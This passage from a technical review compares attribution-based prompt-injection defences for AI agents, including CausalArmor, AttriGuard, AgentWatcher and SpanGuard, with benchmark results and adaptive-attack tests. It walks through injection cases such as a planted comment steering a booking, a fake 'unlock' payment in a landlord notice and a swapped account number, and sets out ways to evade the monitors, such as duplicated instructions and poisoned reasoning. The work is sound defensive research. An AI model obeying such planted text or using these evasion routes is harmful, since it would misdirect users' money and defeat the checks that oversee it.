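Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on the shopping tasks in DoomArena, a framework in which a second language model plays the attacker. The attacker reads the conversation and rewrites the shop's product database accordingly. This makes the test hard, although the attacker does not optimise against CausalArmor's scores. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%, while task completion without an attack fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%. PIGuard, a trained classifier, reduced attack success to 5.57% but cut task completion to 55.13%.

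The paper also proves a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T\,|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

$T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of malicious actions available. $\beta$ is the model's preference for the right action without the rewritten text, and $\gamma$ is the extra preference the rewritten text adds. With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.9%. With $\beta + \gamma = 5$, it is above 1, so it rules nothing out. The proof assumes that the rewritten text favours the right action, so it doesn't show that the flagging rule will find the attack. Kim and colleagues also count malicious tools rather than distinct calls, but a payment tool can send money to any account, so there are far more malicious calls than tools.

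### Two copies of one instruction

An agent can easily collect redundant passages, which leave-one-out tends to miss. Suppose a search result quoted the planted comment before the assistant opened the page. The booking's log-probability is −4 with both copies, −4.2 with either one missing and −40 with neither. Each copy scores 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01, while the user's request still scores 0.1. CausalArmor therefore flags nothing, although removing both copies lowers the log-probability by 1.8 per token. An agent could create the same redundancy by opening the page twice, without any help from the attacker.

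Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss effects that appear only when several spans change together. They argue that an attacker who splits an instruction across several places still needs one decisive passage that turns the set-up into an order, and that this passage will score highly. Their argument reasonably addresses splitting but not copying, because each copy is a decisive passage that the other can replace.

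Testing groups of spans, which they suggest for future work, would help. Removing all the external text at once would expose the two copies and add only one more context to the batch. But it would also remove every fact the assistant had looked up, which would make many ordinary actions look like attacks.

### Reasoning written before the call

Agents usually write some reasoning before they act, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for later steps. If a monitor holds that reasoning fixed, the attribution can assign the injection's influence to the reasoning, just as it can assign credit for the second half of a web address to the first half.

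Kim and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an assistant to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announces a rent increase, and planted text below it claims that the file is in preview mode and that a payment will unlock the rest. The assistant writes in its reasoning that it must make the payment, and looks up past transactions for the details. CausalArmor's rewriting step has removed the planted text from the file, but the assistant makes the payment anyway because its reasoning still includes the conclusion that it must.

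CausalArmor deals with this by replacing all the reasoning that follows a flagged span with a placeholder before the agent tries again. Averaged across the models and attacks tested, this masking reduced attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%. Task completion rose slightly, from 74.61% to 75.11%.

However, CausalArmor masks earlier reasoning only after it has flagged something, so that reasoning is still in place when it computes the scores. Suppose the assistant has already written "I need to book a service to unlock the article." Removing the page might then lower the booking's log-probability only from −4 to −5, while removing the user's request lowers it to −6. Because the request has more influence, CausalArmor doesn't flag the page and never masks the reasoning. Reasoning from the same step as the call is less of a problem, because it is part of $Y$ and the page's score includes the page's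 effect on it. A monitor could avoid the problem with earlier reasoning by masking it in every version of the context before scoring.

### Running the agent again on weakened text

AttriGuard changes all the external text at once, so two copies of an instruction can't cover for each other. It rewrites the text instead of deleting it, with the aim of keeping the facts and weakening anything that might steer the agent. For each step at which the agent proposes tool calls:

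1. A helper model rewrites the results of earlier tool calls to make them less commanding.
2. The same agent runs again from the same point, reading the rewritten results.
3. AttriGuard checks whether each original call survives, meaning that the agent proposes an equivalent one again.
4. Calls that survive go ahead. For the others, the agent gets an empty result with a warning to stay on the user's task.

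The second run could diverge from the first for harmless reasons, such as looking things up in a different order. AttriGuard prevents this with *teacher-forced replay*, which gives the second run the agent's original past actions verbatim and changes only the tool results. The name is slightly confusing because teacher forcing normally means re-scoring a fixed reply, whereas here only the history is fixed and the agent generates a new next call.

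The weakening has three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- Level 1 turns code-like structures into prose, so `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` becomes a sentence giving the amount and the recipient.
- Level 2 also turns commands into reports. An order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending one.
- Level 3 also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.

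With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, 12.17% of attacks still succeeded at level 1, and none succeeded at levels 2 and 3. The completion rate for benign tasks also fell, from 76.47% at level 1 to 70.59% at level 2 and 67.65% at level 3. He et al. use level 2 for their main results.

Part of the improvement seems to come from filtering, because AttriGuard's level 2 instructions tell the helper model to delete anything that the text presents as a message from someone to the AI. Two of the four attacks in the main tests open by announcing an important message from the user to the model, and the 12.17% comes from one of these. Success against these two attacks is therefore weaker evidence that AttriGuard will stop instructions worded in other ways.

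For step 3, exact matching would block too many legitimate calls, since an agent rarely words an email the same way twice. AttriGuard first looks for a call to the same tool. If the arguments are identical apart from formatting, it allows the original call. If they differ, a language model compares the calls in light of the user's task and decides whether to allow the original. Without this *fuzzy matching*, completion of benign tasks fell from 70.59% to 64.71%.

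When He and colleagues had the agent work from the weakened text all the time, it completed only 61.76% of benign tasks. The rewriting loses details, which matters less when the second run serves only as a check.

Poisoned reasoning may also be a problem for AttriGuard. He et al. count any reasoning that came with a past action as part of that action, so in the second run the agent can read an old note that a booking is necessary and propose the booking again. But AttriGuard checks every tool call, including reads, so it may stop the attack at an earlier step. In the landlord example, the agent looked up transactions before it paid, and it might not have looked them up if the notice had been weakened.

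### Re-scoring and regenerating

CausalArmor re-scores a call that the agent has already written, while AttriGuard has the agent write a new one. If the agent always takes the most probable option, regenerating shows an effect only when another option becomes more probable than the original. For example, weakening the page might lower the probability of the booking, treated as a single choice, from 0.9 to 0.6. Re-scoring records a drop of 0.41 in log-probability, but an agent that regenerates the call still proposes the booking. If the booking's probability instead falls to 0.4 and that of sending the email rises to 0.5, the agent proposes the email.

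AttriGuard's measurement is coarse, but it directly tests whether the agent would still act, and it works with services that return only text. The agent also writes new reasoning for the current step, so the test counts any influence that passes through that reasoning. Re-scoring depends on the exact wording of the call, but it scores each passage, so it can locate an attack. AttriGuard weakens everything together, so a failed call doesn't show which page was responsible.

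*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of regeneration that also locates the suspected manipulation. The system asks the agent's model to quote any external text meant to control it, removes the quoted passages, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action in response to the user's original request. A tool call counts as the same only if every argument matches. In most cases, the system intervenes only if removing the text also changes what the agent does when a fixed test prompt replaces the user's request. It intervenes by cleaning the text and letting the agent continue.

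Regenerating also creates more chances for error in long tasks. If each legitimate call has a 98% chance of being allowed, all 18 calls in a travel booking are allowed only about 70% of the time. He and colleagues found that with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, AttriGuard reduced the completion rate for benign travel tasks by about 20 percentage points, which they blame on long sequences of up to 18 calls. They suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them.

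### Attention from every token of the action

AgentWatcher, the system that passes influential text to a second model with written rules, finds that text without removing or rewriting anything. Wang and colleagues feed the user's task, the external text and the proposed action to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and read off its attention weights. For token $i$ of the external text, the score is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{L H |a|} \sum_{j=1}^{|a|} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_{l,h}(i, j),$$

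where $A_{l,h}(i,j)$ is the attention that token $j$ of the action pays to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The sums cover all $|a|$ tokens of the action, all $H$ heads and all $L$ layers.

Single-token scores are noisy. Transformers often gather information about a whole passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, and the words of an instruction can have low weights. AgentWatcher therefore finds the 10-token stretch with the highest average score and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It does this three times, so the second model reads about 630 tokens however long the page is. Keeping the surrounding text also makes it less likely that an instruction is cut in half.

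Wang and colleagues define the input to Llama so that it leaves out the agent's reasoning. This keeps older reasoning from absorbing the attention, as it could if the attribution reproduced the agent's full context. The drawback is that Llama has to connect the action directly to the page, even if the agent took several steps to get from the page to the action.

Average attention also tends to peak on text that the model copied into the action. For the booking, that would include the shop's name in the comment, which helps because the instruction is next to it. If the attacker put the instruction on one page and the shop's details on another, the peaks might fall on the details rather than the instruction.

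The second model, a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, then reads the selected text, the task and the action, and decides whether the text contains an injection. Each check takes about 8 seconds, and Wang and colleagues recommend running it only for actions listed as risky.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers tested all three systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with banking, travel, Slack and office tools. The table shows each paper's own results for one common attack, a message faked to look like it came from the user, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

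| System | Attack success without | Attack success with | Benign tasks without | Benign tasks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| AttriGuard | 33.0% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| AgentWatcher | 46% | 1% | 62% | 58% |

The undefended rates differ because the papers used different set-ups and test cases, so the small differences in the defended rates mean little. With AttriGuard, attack success was 0% for all four attacks and all four agent models, after He and colleagues removed 62 of the 944 cases as outside its scope. AgentWatcher kept attack success at or below 1% for seven agent models and lowered benign task completion by 1 to 4 percentage points. CausalArmor was nearly as effective with stronger agents, but benign completion fell more there, from 89.4% to 82.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 92.8% to 86.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

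With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard used about twice as many input tokens per task as an undefended agent (45,419 compared with 22,770), not counting the helper model's tokens. The average time per task rose from 14 to 41 seconds. With Gemini, token use hardly changed, because the undefended agent used many tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions.

An outside test was less favourable. The AgentSentry team ran CausalArmor and AttriGuard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. Averaged over three kinds of attack, 12.2% of attacks succeeded against CausalArmor, 4.2% against AttriGuard and 26.2% with no defence. None succeeded against AgentSentry. CausalArmor intervened in 57.7% of benign tasks, AttriGuard in 25.8% and AgentSentry in 2.1%. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report removing the kinds of cases that He and colleagues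 had left out. But these reasons probably don't explain why CausalArmor intervened in more than half of benign tasks.

### Attacks without a tool call

An action target can't explain an attack that involves no action. In the original version of the puncture example, the assistant only adds a link to its summary. AttriGuard doesn't check replies without a tool call, and CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, so both would let the link through. He and colleagues list attacks on text as outside their aims and give biased paper reviews as an example. AgentWatcher can cover such cases because Wang and colleagues allow the "action" to be a final answer, but the target is then the whole reply again, with the same risk of dilution.

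Prose can also appear inside a tool call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Priya the full summary, and the comment adds the shop's link to the last line. The second run also proposes an email to Priya, with nearly the same text. Under AttriGuard's instructions, the judging model should allow calls that resemble one from the second run but block those that point to a suspicious address, so the outcome depends on whether it detects the added link.

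CausalArmor would have the opposite problem. Most of the email's words come from the page, so removing the page could lower the email's log-probability by 60, while removing the user's request lowers it by 30. CausalArmor would flag the page whether or not it contained the comment. The rewriting step might then remove the comment, but not because the attribution had detected it.

### Tasks that hand over control

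Some users ask an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. If the user asks for the to-do list in a file to be completed, anyone who can edit the file can add an item without needing an injection. He et al. exclude only cases in which the user lets the external text fully determine the action that the attacker wants. If the user asks the agent to email Alice when a page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page can determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack.

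Attribution can't settle these cases, because the file is the main reason for the action and the user wanted it to be. Kim and colleagues' landlord example is a borderline case, since the user told the assistant to follow the notice's instructions precisely. The same document told the assistant to pay more rent, which was part of the task, and to pay a stranger to unlock the file, which was not.

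AgentWatcher handles delegation through its rules. One rule, for agents with tools, treats content as benign if it comes from a source named in the user's task, so an agent asked to read Alice's email can follow the instructions in it. Taken literally, this rule means the comment on the puncture page would also count as benign, because the user named that page. Other rules forbid instructions that add tasks, and the second model has to determine which rule applies.

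### The right tool with the wrong argument

An attacker may want the agent to make the call the user asked for with only one argument changed. He et al. consider such attacks generally harder to stop, because a list of permitted tools doesn't help. Suppose the user asks for a payment to Alice, and planted text replaces Alice's account number with the attacker's. The user's request adds 2 nats to each of the 12 tokens for the tool and the amount, and the planted text adds 2 nats to each of the 8 tokens of the account number. The request contributes 24 nats in total and the planted text 16, so CausalArmor with a margin of zero would allow the payment.

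Scoring each argument separately would give the planted text by far the highest score for the account number. But the account number in a legitimate payment can also depend on a tool result, because the agent has to look up Alice's number if the user doesn't give it.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 24 cases in which the user authorised an action and supplied all the details, then moved one required detail from the request to a legitimate tool result, leaving the action and its effect unchanged. They had no released code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt its score from the published formula and computed it with Llama and Gemma models.

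The move to an ordinary lookup made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. With Llama, the request's influence fell by 0.43 per token on average and the tool's rose by 0.75, so the gap between them shifted by 1.18. Changing the action to one the user had not authorised, such as a payment to someone else, shifted the gap by only another 0.53, so the score responds to attacks, but less than to the lookup. A threshold that raised no false alarms caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

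This probably explains many of CausalArmor's interventions in benign tasks. In a separate set of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, Ahad and colleagues found that the user's request had the most influence in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 17% when the agent had to look it up.

They also tested the other two systems on authorised actions and matching unauthorised ones. When the external text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher distinguished usefully between the two, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 actions in each group. In another comparison on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero but cut task completion from 60% to 28%, a much larger loss than Wang and colleagues reported.

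AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This happened because the matching step automatically lets a call through if the second run proposes exactly the same one, which it did for 138 of 240 unauthorised actions but only 70 of 240 authorised ones. But among the calls that reached the judging model, it blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones.

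AttriGuard did better in complete runs on 14 tasks with contradictory text. The unauthorised result occurred in 2 of 70 runs with the defence and 17 of 70 without it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised calls, but after none of the nine blocks on authorised calls. Ahad and colleagues also found a bug in the version they tested, in which a block could cause the next batch of calls to skip the check.

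A monitor for payments therefore has to check where the account number came from and whether that source may supply it. Attribution can help identify the source, but checking whether the source is allowed requires a separate rule, for example that account numbers may come from the user or the contact list but never from a web page.

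## What the security tests show, and attackers who know the target

Most of the attacks in the published tests fail against the defences described so far, but this does not show that the defences explain the right number. Each defence combines a target (the number to be explained) with a method for scoring the input and a response, such as masking image tokens, rewriting a page or asking a second model. Any of the three could be stopping the attacks. One way to find out which is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and run the test again.

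### Taking the attribution out

AgentWatcher uses attention to pick out a few windows of text, and a second model checks them for an injection. In one ablation, Wang and colleagues gave the second model all the external text instead. With or without attribution, 1% of one kind of attack and 0% of another succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 22% of each with no defence.

Attribution made more difference with long texts. On LCC, a set of code-completion tasks, 10% of direct attacks succeeded without attribution and 3% with it. The table averages the results over LCC and five other long-text datasets. Direct attacks insert an instruction, and combined attacks use several techniques at once.

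| What the second model reads | Direct attacks | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 58% |
| All the text | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| AgentWatcher's windows | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed passages, ranked by log-probability | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Fixed passages, ranked by AT2 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Fixed passages, ranked by average attention | 8.2% | 4.2% |

AgentWatcher's windows roughly halved the success of direct attacks. With the other three methods, more combined attacks got through than without attribution, because the second model can't catch an instruction that is missing from its input. Wang and colleagues blame the fixed passages, which can split an instruction. All four methods explain the agent's whole action or answer, so the comparison provides no evidence about which target is best.

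Most of the protection seems to come from the second model. Even before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task, only 2% and 0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. AgentWatcher also skips the selection step when the external text is shorter than 630 tokens, which may partly explain the tie on AgentDojo.

AttriGuard's ablation, by He and colleagues, has a similar result. When the agent always worked from the weakened text, with no comparison of tool calls, every attack still failed. The comparison mainly helps the agent complete its tasks.

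CausalArmor differs because it uses attribution to decide whether to intervene at all. If the scores miss an attack, nothing else stops it, so a low attack success rate does show that the scores catch most of the attacks tested. But flagging every action would also catch them, and Kim and colleagues point out that their method ends up doing this as the margin grows. The main benefit they claim for attribution is saving time and sparing harmless content. The false alarm rate therefore matters as much as the attack success rate, and in the AgentSentry team's test, CausalArmor intervened in more than half of benign tasks.

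The response can also matter a great deal when the scores stay the same, as it did when CausalArmor masked the agent's earlier reasoning.

### A defence without a target

*SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses no attribution. SpanGuard splits each tool result into blocks, starting a new one wherever the next sentence is hard to predict from the text before it. A small language model then reads each block separately and removes any that contain an instruction to the assistant that the user's task doesn't authorise. The table shows the paper's results on AgentDojo, averaged over six standard attacks.

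| Defence | GPT-4.1-mini as agent | Llama 3.3 70B as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 25.1% |
| CausalArmor | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| AttriGuard | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| SpanGuard | 0.3% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalArmor and AttriGuard, because Wang, Ma and colleagues tested them with helper models of about 7 billion parameters, weaker than the ones their designers used. Still, a defence can clearly reach a very low attack success rate without explaining anything the agent does.

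The amount of text that the judging model read at once had a large effect. When it judged single sentences, 21.65% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.06% for blocks. When it judged whole tool results, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 19.59% of its tasks under attack. An attribution method could therefore look better than its rivals because of the length of the passages it selects, regardless of its target.

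### What random masking would show

Gradient Token Masking (GTM), the defence for images, has no second model. It blanks out the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores. The natural control is to blank out a random 5%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this, and one of their results shows why it is needed.

According to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, first-token scores contain almost no information about attacks in which the first token is aligned. Yet when they masked the tokens with the highest first-token scores, only 30.91% of these attacks succeeded. They don't give the undefended rate for this set, but similar attacks in the paper nearly always work, so masking probably stopped about two-thirds of them. Either the first-token scores contain useful information, or masking almost any 5% of the image greatly weakens an attack.

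The second explanation is plausible. Suppose an attack depends on $m$ critical tokens and fails if the defence masks any one of them. A random 5% mask then stops it with a probability of about

$$1 - 0.95^m,$$

which is 40% for 10 critical tokens and 92% for 50. Real attacks may survive the loss of a few tokens, in which case random masking would do worse.

The paper's closest equivalent to a random control is a test that blanked out one short stretch of the image at a time, usually with little effect. But a single stretch can miss a small critical region entirely, while a random mask is scattered across the whole image and is more likely to hit some of that region.

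Amara and colleagues included a random control in their jailbreak test, and it produced more than a third of the improvement that attribution did.

A random control would also help explain why GTM lowers scores on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues report virtually no loss on MM-Vet in their main text, but a table in their appendix shows the score falling from 62.3 to 56.8. On HR-Bench-4K, which tests questions about tiny objects in very large pictures, accuracy fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. If random masking lowered scores much less, that would suggest that the norm picks out tokens that matter to the answer whether or not there is an attack.

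### Tests with adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed attacks written without any particular defence in mind. Some of the attacks are too weak to test a defence. Two of the four in He and colleagues' main tests succeeded only 1.47% and 0.23% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, perhaps because its training data included similar text.

An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works and optimises the attack to get past it. The table compares ordinary and adaptive attacks, using each team's tests of its own defence. Where a team reports several adaptive attacks, the table gives the range of results.

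| Defence and setting | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GTM, smaller limit on pixel changes | 0.91% | 4.55–19.09% |
| GTM, larger limit on pixel changes | 0% | 26.36–31.82% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.56% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.84% |
| AgentWatcher, LCC | 2–3% | 3–9% |

**GTM.** Zhang and colleagues found two kinds of adaptive attack that worked. The first penalised reliance on tokens that GTM would mask, and it produced the lower figure in each row. The second applied GTM at every step of the search, so the attack had to work through the tokens that were left. A third kind made no progress in 10,000 steps.

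The first kind tests the target more directly. With the smaller limit, the penalty left the attack with a success rate of only 4.55%, which suggests that hiding from the score made the attack less effective. With the larger limit, the rate was 26.36%, so an attacker with more room to change the picture could often hide and still succeed. The undefended rate at this limit was 68.18%, so the better adaptive attack kept nearly half of its original success.

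These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Every picture allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often with the larger limit. But the undefended success rate fell from 82.73% to 68.18%, so the searches evidently missed some successful attacks. The two working attacks also stopped after 1,000 steps.

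He et al. tested AttriGuard by having a language model rewrite each attack repeatedly, using a description of the defence and feedback on which tool calls it had blocked. They allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.56% of the attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against three other defences. Raising the limit to 500 attempts left the success rate against AttriGuard unchanged but increased it against all three other defences.

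AttriGuard's 6.56% is four cases out of 61, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested AttriGuard with two search methods modelled on He and colleagues' procedure, and 9.7% and 19.4% of attacks succeeded. SpanGuard's own rates were 12.9% and 0%. These percentages all fit a sample of 31 cases, in which case three and six attacks would have succeeded against AttriGuard. AttriGuard did worse in this outside test than in He and colleagues' own, but in both it did much better than defences such as PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injections. PromptArmor let through 48.4% and 51.6% of attacks in Wang, Ma and colleagues' two searches.

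**AgentWatcher.** Wang and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks on LCC. Four added handwritten text to persuade the second model that nothing was wrong, and two used automated searches to fool the agent and the second model together. With the defence in place, the most successful attack was a handwritten one that worked 9% of the time. It worked only 22% of the time with no defence, so the defence stopped little more than half of its successes. The success rate of the strongest search attack fell from 60% to 8%.

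None of the six was designed to mislead the attribution step. The handwritten ones relied on it working properly, because the second model reads the persuasive text only if the attribution selects the passage around the injection. The results therefore show how well the second model resists persuasion, but not whether an attacker could keep the injection out of the selected windows.

Kim and colleagues report no attack optimised against CausalArmor's scores. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which stand-in model computes the scores could run the same model and optimise against it, and they advise operators to keep the model's identity secret or change the model regularly. This advice is reasonable, but if the defence depends on it, the tests have not yet shown that its target is safe.

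### When hiding weakens the attack

An attacker who knows the target will try to keep the score low while still making the model do what they want. A target is safer if lowering the score also weakens the attack.

Leave-one-out has this property under some conditions. The following argument isn't in any of the papers, but it follows directly from the definition of the score. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a reply $y$, let $p_0(y)$ be its probability when the monitor removes the untrusted text, and let $\Delta(y)$ be the score of that text with the whole reply as the target. Then

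$$p(y) = p_0(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)}.$$

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is above a threshold $\theta$. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies that stay at or below it gives

$$P(\text{harmful reply and no alarm}) \le e^{\theta}\, P_0(\text{harmful reply}),$$

where $P_0$ is the probability without the untrusted text. If the assistant would book a service at the tyre shop once in 100,000 runs without the page, and the threshold is 5 nats, an attacker can get an unnoticed booking at most 0.15% of the time, however clever the wording.

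The conditions are demanding. The monitor has to use the agent's own probabilities, and the agent has to sample from them. If the agent always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the probabilities can change what it does. The monitor also has to remove everything the attacker wrote, because a second copy of the comment left on the page would raise $P_0$.

A fixed threshold is hard to use for ordinary text because an accurate summary of any page is far more probable with the page than without it. The bound is more useful for actions that should not depend on the page.

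CausalArmor lacks this protection because it compares the page's influence with the influence of the user's request. An attacker can avoid a flag by raising the request's influence on the harmful action, without lowering the page's. If the request contributes 30 nats, as it did for the email to Priya, the page can contribute 30 as well, and $e^{30}$ is far too large for the bound to rule anything out.

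Gradient scores have no such link to the strength of an attack. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, a function rises to 1 and then stays flat. Moving from $x = 0.9$ to $x = 2$ makes the effect slightly stronger but cuts the gradient from 1 to 0. Removing the input would still reveal the full effect.

Researchers demonstrated the weakness on image classifiers years before anyone used attribution to look for prompt injections. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made barely visible changes to pictures that greatly altered the heat map without changing the predicted class. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues made the heat map match a pattern they chose. They traced the problem to the curvature of the network's function, which lets the gradient change a lot while the output hardly changes.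 These attackers only had to preserve a classification, which is easier than making a language model write a particular reply, but GTM's results suggest that language models have the same weakness.

### Applying the test to each target

The adaptive tests above cover only two attribution targets, the norm and the action. The judgements about the other three are inferences from how their scores work.

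The first-token target does worst when the attacker wants to influence a later part of the reply. The attacker can then hide without giving anything up, because the comment on the puncture page can produce the link without affecting the word "The". If the first token is the whole answer, as in a spam filter, the attacker can't hide without failing, because a comment with a leave-one-out score of zero has had no effect on the label.

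The hidden-state norm target should also be easy to evade, because later tokens never attend to the vector whose length it explains. GTM masks a fixed share of the image, so an attacker only needs to change the tokens' ranking. The measured increase to 31.82% is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the norm is worse than other gradient targets, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same adaptive attacks against them.

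How well the **sequence target** resists an informed attacker depends on how the monitor uses the scores. With leave-one-out and a fixed threshold, the bound applies. If the monitor only ranks passages, the attacker can let the rest of a long reply push other passages to the top without weakening the attack. Scoring each sentence separately makes this harder. With gradients, the sequence target has the same weakness as any other gradient target, although it at least includes the tokens the attacker cares about.

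The **contrastive target** has a bound of its own. Let $c$ be the first token of the link and $f$ the token that would have ended the summary. At the point where the two replies diverge,

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(f)} = \frac{P_0(c)}{P_0(f)}\, e^{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the leave-one-out score for the contrast. With the earlier clean probabilities of 0.001 and 0.95, a score of 3 nats allows the link a probability of at most about 2%. The attacker can't escape by making the ending more likely too, because that would reduce the chance of the link. The protection disappears if the attacker can influence the choice of foil.

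The **action target** has the best evidence. An attacker who wants a payment has to get the agent to propose one, and the proposal has to survive AttriGuard's second run. He and colleagues examined every attack that got through and found that the attackers had removed the commanding language. The agent took the action anyway because it was a plausible step in the user's task. All of these attacks aimed to get the agent to open a particular website.

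We would expect this if hiding weakens the attack. The attackers could pass the test only with an action that the agent was already inclined to take, which corresponds to a large $P_0$ in the bound. Opening a website can still be dangerous, because the page may contain another injection, but most attackers want to achieve much more than that.

The finding doesn't extend to every method that explains an action. AgentWatcher scores text by attention, and an instruction might influence an action without receiving much attention directly from the action's tokens, for example through the agent's earlier reasoning. The protection is also weaker when the attacker wants to change only one argument in a call the user requested.

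### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the five targets with everything else held constant. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their comparisons of the first-token logit with the norm use the same model, attacks and masking. But they cover only two targets, leave out random masking and use no adaptive attacks. A fuller experiment could work as follows:

1. **Model.** Use open models, one that reads images and one that acts as an agent, since gradients and the norm require access to the model's internals.
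2. **Attacks.** Plant each injection in a known place and save the reply to the same input without it. Half the attacks should leave the first token unchanged. The manipulation should begin early in some replies and hundreds of tokens in for others, and some attacks should end in a tool call.
3. **Targets.** Score every input with all the targets that apply to it. Do this once with gradients and once with leave-one-out, so that a weakness of one method doesn't count against a target.
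4. **Response.** Delete or mask the same amount of input each time, with no rewriting and no second model.
5. **Controls.** Repeat the test with random scores, with the exact manipulated tokens as the target, and with the planted text itself removed.

The last two controls would separate different kinds of failure. If removing the planted text stops an attack but masking based on attribution to the exact manipulated tokens doesn't, the problem is the scoring method or the amount of masking, and changing the target won't fix it. If masking works with the exact tokens as the target but not with the first token, the problem is the target.

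The researchers should report where the planted text ranks as well as how many attacks succeed, because masking can stop an attack without finding its source. They should also run the same masking on clean inputs to measure how much it harms ordinary tasks.

The sample has to be much larger than in the existing tests. If each target had its own sample, reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the logit and the norm on Zhang and colleagues' aligned attacks would take about 770 attacks per target. That is about seven times as many as they appear to have used. Testing every target on the same attacks would reduce the number needed.

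A second round would give an attacker the same search budget against each target. For each resulting attack, the researchers would record its success rate without a defence and the score of the planted text. Plotting one against the other would test the principle. For a safe target, the attacks with low scores would also rarely work.
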